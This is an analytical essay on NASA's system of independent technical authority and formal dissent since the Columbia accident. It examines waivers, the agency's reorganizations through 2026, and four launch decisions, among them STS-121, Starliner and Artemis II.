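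Curlee is a critic of the administration, which says it is restoring objectivity. In February 2026 the CIA retracted intelligence products that its director, John Ratcliffe, said did not meet its standards of impartiality. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's separate review of a 2016 election assessment found real problems, including a rushed timetable. Her complaint about the rules holds whichever side is right about those papers. The standards bind analysts but not the leaders who can suppress their work, and the ombudsman who hears complaints of political pressure reports to the same chain of command that may be applying it. She wants Congress to require a written reason for every recall, preserve the dissents, and let the ombudsman report directly to the oversight committees.

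## NASA's technical authority: who may approve a departure from the rules

Israel's Control Department could write a damning paper, but the analysts it criticized could carry on as before. NASA's main organizational reform after the Columbia accident gave critics more power by requiring an engineer outside the program to agree before the program departs from important technical requirements. If the engineer refuses to sign, the launch has to wait until managers fix the problem, make a better case or persuade someone more senior.

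A waiver is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Large engineering projects need waivers because some requirements turn out to be impossible to meet and others turn out not to matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to change who granted waivers.

### What the Board asked for

In 2003 the Space Shuttle Program decided whether to grant its own waivers. It also controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety effort and the technical requirements, so a manager who refused a waiver would delay his own launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that this arrangement provided no effective check.

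Waivers had piled up under this system. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if they failed, and 3,233 of these, about three in four, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup, so granting this many was less reckless than it sounds. But more than 36% of the waivers, well over a thousand, had gone ten years without review. That is harder to excuse, because in that time parts wear, flights produce new data, and a replacement that was once impossible may become practical.

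The Board recommended creating an independent Technical Engineering Authority with at least eight functions (R7.5-1). Most of these functions correspond to a problem the Board had found.

| Function of the new authority | Situation in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain the technical standards | The program controlled the requirements it had to meet |
| Grant all waivers to those standards, as the only body able to do so | The program approved its own departures |
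| Analyze trends and risks, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise | The data sat in several databases that nobody could easily combine |
| Own the failure analyses and hazard reports | Some reports accepted a hazard "based on experience from previous flights" |
| Analyze hazards across the whole vehicle | Since 2001 the program had required Boeing to do this only for subsystems |
| Decide what is and is not an anomalous event | Managers had given the foam strike of October 2002 a lower status |
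| Verify launch readiness independently | One official ran a safety review that covered his own activities |
| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | The Board wanted recertification before any flights beyond 2010 |

Deciding what counts as an anomaly affects what everyone else can see. NASA's problem-reporting database included foam strikes on the shuttle's heat shield only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies, so an engineer who searched it for a trend would have found fewer strikes than had happened. When a manager downgraded one strike, engineers lost evidence that might have made the next one look more serious.

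The Board wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. At the time, each program "bought" its safety staff's services from a field center, and so paid the people who were supposed to check it. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had objected to this in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA never adopted the recommendation.

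The Board held that even honest program managers have to care about cost and schedule, so somebody else should control the requirements. It had seen this work in the US Navy. In the submarine safety program SUBSAFE, a program manager who wants to relax a requirement needs the approval of two bodies, one with final authority over the requirement and another that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

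The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. The Board credited its work with helping to achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have bought different rockets and paid for different amounts of testing. Intensive training and a director who serves at least eight years also contributed to Naval Reactors' record. These examples show that organizations with separate technical authorities can be very safe, but they don't show how much of that safety comes from the separation.

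### One request before and after

An outside authority could have made a difference after the foam strike of October 2002. NASA wanted to launch the next mission, STS-113, before anyone had found out why a large piece of foam had come off.

At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project presented its reasons for flying. According to the Board, these restated earlier assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged them. The program accepted the argument and the mission flew safely. At Columbia's readiness review, nobody mentioned the October strike. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham of the Mission Management Team asked for the reasoning NASA had used to launch STS-113 and called it "lousy" in an email.

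Only someone inside the program could have refused, and refusing would have delayed their own program. Managers could also easily avoid treating the matter as a request for permission, because they had not classed the strike as an anomaly and so could discuss it as a maintenance question.

Under R7.5-1, the new authority would first have decided whether the foam strike was an anomaly. The tank project would then have had to ask the authority for a waiver, because the tank did not meet its specification. The authority could have demanded evidence that foam would not break a wing panel, most obviously from the firing test that investigators ran only after the accident. If the authority had refused the waiver, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground until the project fixed the tank or made a better case. The recommendation does not describe an appeal, though the NASA administrator would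 have been senior to both sides.

The authority might not have refused, since an independent official who shared the general lack of concern about foam in 2002 would probably have signed. The authority enables an engineer who has doubts to stop a launch, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has them. The other functions the Board recommended for it might have helped, because people whose job is to analyze trends are more likely to notice foam repeatedly coming off the same place.

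NASA's current procedure still requires a signature from outside the project but divides the responsibility. Under NPR 7120.5, the agency's requirements for managing space flight programs, a project that can't meet a requirement must justify the departure and explain the risk. Whoever owns the requirement decides whether to allow the departure. If the decision leaves a risk to safety or to the mission's success, the responsible technical authority must formally agree that the risk is acceptable. If people could be hurt, those at risk or their representative must also consent. The program manager then formally accepts the risk.

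When the technical authority refuses, the manager can change the hardware, gather more evidence or take the dispute up both chains of command as far as the administrator, who may side with the program. This arrangement is weaker than the one the Board described, because programs still own some of their requirements and the authority only concurs in many decisions that the Board wanted it to make. It may be better in one respect, because the manager who wants to take the risk has to sign for it and can't later say that the engineers approved it.

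### The first version

The Board wanted NASA to complete 15 of its 29 recommendations before the shuttle flew again, but R7.5-1 was not one of them. Another recommendation, R9.1-1, required only a "detailed plan" for the authority before the next launch, followed by annual reports to Congress. Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the House science committee, said he and a colleague had suggested a requirement like this to the Board. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), he was already worried that NASA was advertising changes to its safety organization that did not seem to address the problems the Board had found.

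NASA appointed a 25-member panel of outsiders, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check its progress. In an interim report (2004), the group found that the plan for the technical authority was still being worked out and was "a long time away from evaluation". It warned against mistaking progress for accomplishment.

By 2005 NASA had made its chief engineer the Independent Technical Authority. He delegated his power through written warrants to individual engineers, each responsible for a system, such as part of the shuttle, or a technical discipline. These technical warrant holders could approve or refuse departures from the requirements in their area. A program manager knew whose agreement he needed, and a warrant holder could not shift responsibility for a decision to a committee.

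The new authority came fairly close to what the Board had in mind. According to the Task Group's assessment, published by SpaceRef, it took technical requirements out of shuttle management's direct control. It provided a check on waivers because the program's budget and schedule pressures did not constrain it. The Task Group concluded that NASA had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations.

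That verdict was about a new organization with almost no record. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) assessed the recommendations that NASA had to meet before flying, so it could pass the technical authority based on a good plan and some early appointments. A better test would have been to count how many waiver requests the warrant holders refused and how many of those refusals survived an appeal, but it was too early to do this in mid-2005.

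Seven members of NASA's Return to Flight Task Group thought its overall picture was too flattering and attached a separate statement to the final report. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, wrote that assessing the recommendations one at a time "may leave an impression of accomplishment" that was not the whole story. According to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005), the seven complained that NASA had set unrealistic deadlines, cut technical corners to meet them, and not led or managed the overall effort effectively. They acknowledged that hindsight made it difficult to be objective.

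The lead author, Dan Crippen, knew the organizational reforms well. Slides from the Return to Flight Task Group's *Public Meeting June 2005* (2005) list him as head of the panel that assessed the management recommendations, including R7.5-1. His panel's work is consistent with his dissent, because NASA could satisfy each recommendation on paper while launch-date pressure, which the technical authority existed to resist, continued to shape engineering decisions elsewhere.

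The seven also published their statement too late to affect the decision to fly the shuttle Discovery. It came out eight days after Discovery had landed from the first mission since Columbia. It did record their disagreement permanently and under their own names, which is more than most of the dissenters in Israel achieved.

### Moving the authority to the field centers

The warrant system did not last long. By 2007, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA had moved most of the authority to its field centers, such as Johnson in Houston and Marshall in Alabama, where most of its engineers work. This basic design remains in place.

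The authority starts with the administrator and passes to three officials at headquarters. The chief engineer is responsible for engineering, the chief of safety and mission assurance for safety, and the chief health and medical officer for dangers to the crew's health. Authority over engineering and safety then passes to the center directors, who delegate it to their engineers and safety staff. Some of these people are assigned to a single program and attend its meetings, but they answer to the center, not the program manager. NASA's rules also require their funding to be independent of the program.

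The division into three fields departs from the Board's design. The Board admired Naval Reactors partly because the people who owned the technical requirements were also responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate office. NASA has kept engineering and safety apart. A program therefore has to satisfy more than one authority, which makes it harder for a single complacent official to let a problem through, but each authority may assume that another has examined the difficult part. A separate medical authority clearly makes sense, since engineers have no particular expertise in how much radiation an astronaut should receive.

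Critics object mainly to the role of the centers. A center depends on large programs for work, jobs and prestige, so its director has good reason to keep the managers of those programs happy. An engineer who blocks a launch may disappoint his own director as well as the program manager. The funding rule protects his salary this year, but it doesn't guarantee that his center will win the next program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had seen a similar danger at Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors worked inside the division that prepared the shuttle for launch and risked becoming too "familiar" with the work they checked.

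NASA answers that authorities who are further from a program know less about it. An official at headquarters sees a finished request, often long after the engineers have settled the important choices, and has to rely on the program to explain it. An engineer who has followed the hardware for years is more likely to spot what the request leaves out. The Board's own evidence supports this. The Board described safety staff who lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so they had to either rubber-stamp the program's work or try to out-argue people who almost always had more information.

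The organizations the Board admired avoided much of this conflict, but at some expense. Naval Reactors regularly rotated senior headquarters staff into the field. The Aerospace Corporation, the equivalent of a $500 million enterprise, had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could run its own analyses and stay independent. An agency that won't pay for a second set of experts has to give up either some independence or some direct knowledge of the hardware. NASA mostly chose checkers who know the hardware but work alongside the program's staff, rather than independent ones who would depend on the program for information.

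The choice seems defensible to me in principle only if someone outside the centers also watches for deference. Congress gave part of that job to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which it had created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the panel must report on the agency's safety culture and its compliance with the Columbia recommendations. Because the panel can only advise, it has considerable independence but little power.

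### Staff cuts and a protest in 2025

At the start of 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* called open reprisal for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" and said the panel had neither witnessed it nor heard evidence of it. The panel was more concerned about subtler discouragement, such as a dismissive or disdainful reply. It warned that "organizational silence", in which employees cannot or will not speak up, would be devastating at NASA.

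Six months later, some NASA employees used the same term to describe the agency. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Looking at Organizational Change Amid Workforce and Budget Cutbacks* (2025) reports that NASA's leaders discussed a possible reorganization at a town hall on June 25, as the agency prepared for large cuts to its budget and workforce. KVIA traces the staff's complaint about the technical authority to plans the leaders mentioned there.

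In July a group of current and former employees sent *The Voyager Declaration* to Sean Duffy, the interim administrator. They objected to any change to the technical authority "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance", especially changes made in anticipation of budget cuts. They called the document a formal dissent, NASA's term for a disagreement that someone asks higher management to review. They addressed it to Duffy because he was the last step in the chain of technical authority.

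Nearly 300 people signed the Voyager Declaration, some anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to *Nearly 300 NASA scientists sign 'Voyager Declaration'* (2025). Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, organized the declaration, most of which concerns canceled missions, research cuts, contracts and workforce programs. It does not identify a wrongly granted waiver or an engineer whom managers overruled, so it is weak evidence that the technical authority had already failed, though it is good evidence that some staff feared for the authority's independence.

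The signatories' choice of whom to write to also points to a limit in the design. Technical authority is independent of programs, but it comes from the administrator, who answers to the president for the agency's budget and schedule. When a complaint concerns the administrator's own plans, no one in the chain of technical authority is independent of the person responsible for them.

NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, replied that the agency would never compromise on safety and would design any reductions "to protect safety-critical roles" (Chang, 2025, *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*). This promise to protect roles leaves open whether the people in them would keep the power and the experienced colleagues they need to refuse a request.

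### The position in 2026

The safety panel, chaired by Susan Helms, returned to the subject in February 2026. Helms, a retired Air Force general and former astronaut, had been one of the seven dissenting members of the Task Group in 2005. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists four things the panel considers essential to technical authority: assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders. The first repeats the condition the Board set in 2003. The other three address problems that can arise after an agency has written that condition into its rules.

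Resources were the most immediate worry. The cuts were set to reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, and the panel warned that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed. A technical authority can keep all its formal powers despite such cuts. But an engineer who has lost the colleagues who could check a contractor's calculation will find it hard to justify a refusal, and may sign off because he can't say exactly what is wrong.

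The panel also examined NASA's fixed-price contracts for spacecraft that companies were still developing. It concluded that using these contracts too early had blurred the responsibilities of NASA and its contractors and left the agency less able to maintain technical oversight. The technical authority can refuse a waiver only for a requirement that NASA has imposed, so it has fewer opportunities to refuse when a contract leaves more of the design to the company.

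The panel also made a recommendation about the Board's sixth function, deciding what counts as an anomalous event. According to NASA, the panel wanted the agency to require that officials declare mishaps and high-visibility close calls promptly. NASA was still slow to do this 23 years after Columbia. It had just classified the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, well over a year after the flight.

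In May 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reorganized the agency. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator and most senior civil servant, also became chief engineer (NASA, 2026). The center directors continued to report to Kshatriya, while the directorates that run NASA's missions began reporting directly to Isaacman. NASA said the dual appointment would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

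Kshatriya now heads the engineering authority and supervises the centers that exercise it, while the mission directorates report separately to the administrator. An engineer at a center who refuses a waiver could therefore have a powerful ally at headquarters. The conflict of interest would have been much worse if the mission directorates had still reported to Kshatriya, because he would have supervised both the programs and the people checking them.

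Even so, the arrangement fits poorly with the Board's condition that the authority have no responsibility for schedule or cost. An associate administrator has to consider both, and Isaacman described the reorganization as a way to save money and speed up missions. The Board had also objected when a single safety official at Johnson held four roles spanning the center, the program and headquarters. Combining the posts of chief engineer and associate administrator removes a person who might have disagreed. This matters most when a dispute reaches the administrator, who could previously have received different advice from the two officials.

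SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that Brian Hughes, the new director of Kennedy Space Center, has no aerospace background and had led President Trump's campaign in Florida. NASA justified putting technical authority in the centers by saying that people there know the hardware. That justification is weaker when the director has to rely on one side's judgment in a technical dispute. Hughes can still delegate technical decisions to Kennedy's engineers, and a director doesn't have to be an engineer to back one.

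Neither NASA's announcement nor SpacePolicyOnline's account mentions a change to the waiver rules or to the separate funding of the technical authorities, so the formal system of early 2025 appears to have survived, with fewer staff under it and fewer separate people at the top. On November 1, after a retirement, the astronaut Christina Koch became acting deputy chief engineer (Dodson, 2026, *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer*). Koch had flown on the Artemis II mission earlier that year, so her own life had depended on the technical authorities' decisions.

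## NASA's dissent procedure in four decisions to fly

NASA's technical authorities can refuse to sign, but most of the agency's engineers have no such power. Under the space flight rules reissued in December 2024 (NASA, 2024), the working-level engineers who do the detailed analysis hold no technical authority. They must raise problems with the program manager, their own engineering managers or the program's chief engineer. If none of those people agrees, an engineer can take the problem to more senior officials through a procedure called formal dissent. A technical authority who disagrees with a program manager uses the same procedure.

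### How a disagreement becomes formal

The rules give a team member three choices when managers make a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Most disagreements probably end with the second choice, which leaves no record. An engineer might choose it because the decision seems mistaken but tolerable, or because they are afraid of the boss, and nobody who reads the file later can tell which.

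An engineer who does dissent goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint paper. It sets out the facts they agree on, each position with its rationale and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each side approves it.
2. They send the paper to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. Management documents its decision, gives it to the dissenter and the notified managers, and adds it to the program's records.
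4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to successively higher levels, as far as the NASA administrator.

In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterward. A center director can also ask for the dispute to reach the top of the agency faster.

In 1973, one superior could stop Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers. Notifying a second level of management prevents this. Writing a joint paper also forces the dissenter to be specific. An opponent who had to agree on the facts with the head of Israel's Control Department in 2023 would have asked him what kind of "confrontation" he expected. But with a joint paper, the dissenter can't remain anonymous and needs the cooperation of someone who may be annoyed. The rules forbid retribution but set no deadline for either the paper or the answer.

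They also leave a gap on the third of the five questions, whether the person deciding gives reasons in reply. Both sides must give their reasons in the joint paper, and the manager who rules on it must document a decision, but the text doesn't explicitly require the manager to explain it.

When a technical authority dissents, the program manager may inform the next level and then "proceed at risk" during the appeal if that seems best for the program. This makes sense for a design that engineers can still change. Nobody can undo a launch, so an appeal still pending at liftoff is of very little use.

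NASA set out to formalize the process in 2007 as "Dissenting Opinion Resolution" (*7120.5D Overview*, 2007). It adopted the current name in 2020 and added the faster route in the 2021 revision of its space flight rules. That revision was due to expire on August 3, 2026, according to NASA's index of directives, though NASA often extends such dates.

### Getting the missing data

The more senior person who hears an appeal may have no better evidence than the people below them. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), created in 2003, can gather that evidence. NASA (2004) described its work as independent testing, analysis and review of problems across the agency.

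Engineers can bring the NESC a problem even if their own program has declined to pursue it. NASA headquarters pays for the center, so it can run a test without asking for money from the program whose hardware is in doubt. A small permanent staff assembles a team of specialists for each assessment, and a board of senior engineers reviews the result. The reports have a standard section for alternative viewpoints, where team or board members who reject the conclusions can explain why. Often this section states that there were none, which at least shows that someone asked for dissenting views.

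However, the NESC can only make recommendations, and a program manager can disagree with them. It also borrows many of its specialists from the centers that build and fly the hardware, so its independence depends more on its funding and reporting line than on outside staff.

### STS-121: two votes against launch

The first shuttle to fly after Columbia, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam. It came from a long ramp on the external tank, and NASA removed that ramp before the next mission, STS-121. But NASA left the foam on the ice/frost ramps, which cover the brackets that hold pipes to the tank. Engineers were working on a new design, but it wasn't ready.

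At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned those ramps. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them.

Griffin said publicly that NASA was risking the vehicle and the rest of the shuttle program but not the crew. The astronauts could inspect the shuttle in orbit, and if they found serious damage, they could wait at the International Space Station for a rescue. He also argued that delaying the launch would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010 and create worse schedule pressure later.

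Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the foam did not threaten the crew's safe return. They did not change their recommendation but said they supported Griffin's decision. They could not have appealed it within NASA, because appeals within the agency ended with him.

By the end of the dispute, the objection had made it clear to everyone that NASA was accepting a danger to the orbiter, and why. Others could check Griffin's first reason by asking how long the station could support extra people and how soon a second shuttle could launch. His second reason, that a delay in 2006 would lead to haste in 2009, may well have been right, but it is more troubling because a manager can use the same argument to justify almost any launch.

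Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17. Concern about the ramps continued after the flight, largely because engineers already had a project under way to fix the problem. NASA kept redesigning the ramps and flew new versions on later tanks.

### STS-119: a month's delay

In November 2008 a piece broke off a valve on the shuttle Endeavour during launch. The valve was one of three that regulated the flow of hydrogen gas from the engines back to the external tank to keep the tank pressurized. Endeavour was unharmed, but a fragment could in principle puncture a pipe and let hydrogen escape. The next mission, STS-119, was due to launch in February 2009 with the same kind of valve.

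Managers postponed the launch this time, whereas after the foam strike of October 2002 they had flown the next mission. A readiness review on February 20 lasted more than twelve hours and ended without approval, because reviewers were not satisfied that engineers understood how likely another break was or what a fragment would do.

Specialists from across the agency, including the NESC, fired fragments at pipes to see what it took to make a hole. They also developed a way to use electric currents to find cracks that earlier inspections could miss. A second review on March 6 approved the flight, with valves that had passed the new inspection. Discovery launched on March 15, about a month later than planned.

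The doubters got their tests, which gave both sides new information and settled most of the disagreement, and no administrator had to overrule anyone. The valves stayed under scrutiny on later missions.

STS-119 is the strongest example in favor of NASA's reforms, but it was also an easier case than STS-121. The doubters wanted a few weeks and some tests that engineers were able to run. Before STS-121 in 2006, Scolese and O'Connor wanted new hardware, which would have taken much longer. The STS-119 decision therefore doesn't show that managers would accept an objection that required a long delay.

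### Starliner: the launch

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. As it approached, five thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Controllers and the crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that NASA's investigators later endorsed the decision to continue, because backing away might have made the thruster problems worse.

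Thrusters had already failed on both uncrewed tests, ten on the first in 2019 and three on the second in 2022, according to *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff (Isaacman, 2026). After the 2019 flight, NASA and Boeing formed a joint team to review two software errors and a communications failure, according to NASA's announcement at the time. Isaacman writes that the inquiries into both flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly".

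Tests before the 2019 flight had suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question. The investigators concluded that this decision misrepresented how serious the danger was.

Much of the pressure came from NASA's goal of having two different American spacecraft that could carry crews. SpaceX's Crew Dragon was already flying. According to Aerospace America, investigators found that this goal at times overrode technical concerns. Witnesses also routinely said they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The launch date kept slipping by small amounts, so the program spent 41 months of a five-year period within six months of a scheduled launch, too close to start a long investigation.

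Neither Isaacman's letter nor The Space Review's account mentions a formal dissent against the launch. Nobody may have felt strongly enough to file one, but the investigators' findings about what happened in orbit suggest a more troubling reason.

### Starliner: the return

NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in Starliner. It spent the summer studying flight data and testing thrusters on the ground in New Mexico. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, about this period.

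Some of them thought that optimistic people in the program and at Boeing were lobbying rather than presenting the data objectively. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The Columbia board had criticized the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003.

Ordinary bad management made it worse. Several people described yelling. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Scientific American reports that technical teams had too little time to evaluate the data and that staff complained it wasn't shared openly enough.

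The formal procedure may also have been hard to use, because people can formally dissent only after a decision has been made. In the account that NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, gave soon afterward, reported by The Space Review in 2024, there was at one stage no decision to dissent from. Managers were asking whether people had enough data for a good decision, and most people wanted more work. Someone who objects to the direction of a discussion, or to the optimism of the slides, has to wait until managers decide something, and by then fewer options may remain.

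The cautious side won, and NASA sent Starliner back empty in September 2024. The astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon the following March. Officials called the decision unanimous, and the program's manager, Steve Stich, described the meetings as tense but not heated. Stich may have meant different meetings, and people who have shouted at each other for weeks can still vote the same way. But the public heard only the calm version for seventeen months, and calling the decision unanimous again hid a good deal of disagreement.

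### No mishap

NASA's most serious mishap category, Type A, includes events that cause at least $2 million in direct costs or a spacecraft's unexpected departure from controlled flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Starliner had temporarily lost control, and its problems cost about a hundred times the $2 million threshold. Yet in 2024 NASA declared neither a mishap nor a "high-visibility close call", the lesser label it had given the 2019 flight.

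Isaacman writes that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the choice and that the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself, much as Aman's Palestinian section had done in September 2023.

The missing label mattered in practice because a Type A mishap requires an independent review and goes into a database where engineers on other programs can find it. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, argued that declaring one soon after docking would also have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about the crew's return. The panel wants a rule on prompt declarations that, according to SpaceQ, would cover any anomalous event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft. Such a rule would leave managers less room to consider how the label might look.

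An independent team investigated from February to November 2025. On February 19, 2026, Isaacman published its report and reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap. He had reasons to be hard on Starliner, since his predecessors had made the decisions and he had twice flown on its competitor. But the team had finished its report before he took office in December, so the main findings don't depend on his motives. NASA blacked out much of the technical section, so outsiders can assess the findings about management more easily than those about the thrusters.

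### Artemis II: the critics

In late 2022 the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield's material, Avcoat, is supposed to char and wear away gradually, but it had cracked in more than 100 places, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. NASA concluded that Avcoat was not permeable enough to vent the gas that built up inside it during Orion's long, skipping reentry. The shield for Artemis II, the first crewed flight, was even less permeable because NASA had changed it to make its bond strength easier to test.

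NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) records that in May 2024 engineers were still considering whether to modify the heat shield or change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the path. An independent team led by Paul Hill also reviewed the problem, but NASA heavily redacted the team's report before releasing it, which gave critics another reason for suspicion.

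The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut with expertise in heat shields. He no longer worked for NASA, so he could not use formal dissent, which is open only to members of a program's team. He could still write and give interviews.

On January 8, 2026, three weeks after becoming administrator, Isaacman brought Camarda, fellow former astronaut Danny Olivas and a few other experts together with Hill and the engineers who had investigated the shield for a meeting that lasted more than three hours. Isaacman said at the start that he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision to fly, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by The Silicon Graybeard (2026). Camarda describes the meeting more angrily in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*. He writes that he expected a technical discussion, heard Isaacman declare the decision final, and was not allowed to present his position.

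In both accounts, the critics heard NASA's reasons after the administrator had made up his mind, so the meeting was unlikely to change his decision.

Some of the reasons were good. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257* describes how engineers had studied what would happen if large chunks of the shield came completely off the composite base underneath. This answers a critic better than another argument that the chunks will stay on, because it covers the case where the critic is right.

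Hill replied that the critics lacked information, and that his own experts had needed weeks to understand the problem even with help from NASA's engineers. He may have been right, but NASA had withheld much of that information by redacting his team's report, so it can't fairly hold the critics' ignorance against them.

The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that two concerned former astronauts appeared to accept the decision after the January meeting. That is consistent with a CNN report carried by KQ2, in which Olivas called the Artemis shield a "deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but believed the agency had the problem under control. Camarda, however, protested in his account of the meeting.

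### Artemis II: the result

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and four astronauts splashed down safely on April 10. Orion had lost much less char than on Artemis I, and the missing pieces were smaller. The early observations also matched heating tests NASA ran on the ground after the first flight, according to New Space Economy's *NASA's Post-Artemis II Mission Assessment* (2026).

NASA kept examining the shield. It had filmed the reentry from aircraft to see when the char came off, and it planned to take samples and X-ray the interior over the summer. By September the verdict was that the shield had performed really well, according to an article reposted by *Raumfahrt* (2026).

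This supports NASA's engineers more strongly than the crew's survival alone would. They had explained why the first shield cracked and predicted that a different path would reduce the damage. If Orion had landed safely but with as many holes as in 2022, that prediction would have been wrong and Camarda would have had the stronger argument.

It doesn't show that Isaacman was right to decide before the critics spoke. He could have heard Camarda out, reached the same decision and launched on the same day.

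The four cases compare as follows on the five questions.

| Question | STS-121 | STS-119 | Starliner | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded? | Yes, as two votes against launch | Yes, at the readiness reviews | Partly; investigators recovered much of it through interviews | Yes, by the critics themselves |
| Reached the person deciding? | Yes | Yes | Unclear before launch; yes before the return | Yes, but late |
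| Answered with reasons? | Yes, in public | Yes, with new tests | Inadequately before launch; with ground tests before the return | Yes, though NASA redacted the independent review |
| Acted on? | No, NASA launched before the redesign was ready | Yes, the launch waited | Not before launch; yes for the return | NASA had already changed the flight path but kept the shield |
| Kept open afterward? | Yes, through the redesign | Yes, through inspections | Only after a new investigation | Yes, through inspections |

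### What a safe flight shows

Everyone survived all four flights, but a safe landing is very weak evidence that the people who objected to STS-121 and Artemis II were wrong.

Suppose a dissenter puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 20 and the manager puts it at 1 in 200. They disagree by a factor of ten, and an observer has no idea which of them to believe. Then the flight lands safely. The dissenter had expected this with a probability of 95%, and the manager with a probability of 99.5%. By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence in the manager should rise from 50% to

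$$\frac{0.995}{0.995+0.95}\approx 51\%.$$

Raising that confidence to 90% would take 48 safe flights in a row. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever even the pessimist expects the flight to succeed. Dissenters at NASA nearly always do expect success, since few engineers who thought a shuttle would probably explode would wait for a readiness review to say so.

The calculation counts only whether a flight ends in survival or disaster, but engineers can learn far more than that from the hardware. Artemis II's heat shield gave them a measurement that bore directly on the dispute. Starliner's empty capsule landed safely, which could have seemed to vindicate anyone who had argued for putting the astronauts on board. But a thruster in the crew module had failed on the way down, leaving only one working thruster for one direction of control. The investigators concluded that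 losing that one too would have killed a crew.

After a safe flight, someone should therefore check whether the part that worried the dissenter behaved as the managers had said it would. NASA's procedure is weakest here. The dissent rules place management's decision in the program's own records but don't require anyone to reopen an overruled dissent after the flight. The foam ramps, the valves and the heat shield were all re-examined because each had become a famous problem with engineers assigned to it. An obscure dissent about an obscure part would have neither the attention nor the assigned engineers to prompt a review.

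### A clear conscience or a reason on paper

Critics suspect that such procedures mostly make people feel better. The dissenter has done his duty and can stop arguing, the manager can say that he listened to everyone, and colleagues who see a signed dissent in the file may assume that somebody has dealt with it. On this view, recording an objection makes a risky launch easier to approve, because the manager would have felt more uneasy if the objection were still open.

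STS-121 fits this description uncomfortably well. Scolese and O'Connor registered their opposition, said they supported the decision, and the shuttle launched with everyone's position respected. The January meeting on Artemis II fits too, because NASA could point to three hours of open discussion with its critics in front of reporters, although it had already made its decision.

The opposing view is that a manager who overrules a named expert must give a reason, and that reason can turn out to be wrong. Without the two dissenting votes in 2006, Griffin might never have had to tell the public that he was prepared to risk an orbiter. If the station had run short of supplies, he would have had to answer for his claim that the crew could shelter there.

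Both effects can operate in the same decision, and the four cases aren't enough to tell which is usually stronger. All four became public, and nobody has published how many formal dissents NASA receives or how many succeed. But Starliner suggests what can happen when disagreement stays informal. Managers could describe the debate as calm, and it took a separate investigation and dozens of interviews to establish what people had thought. If the doubters had put their case in a joint paper before launch, managers would have had to write down why it was safe to fly thrusters that might overheat. They might still have launched with a clear conscience, but investigators would have known whose reasoning had failed.

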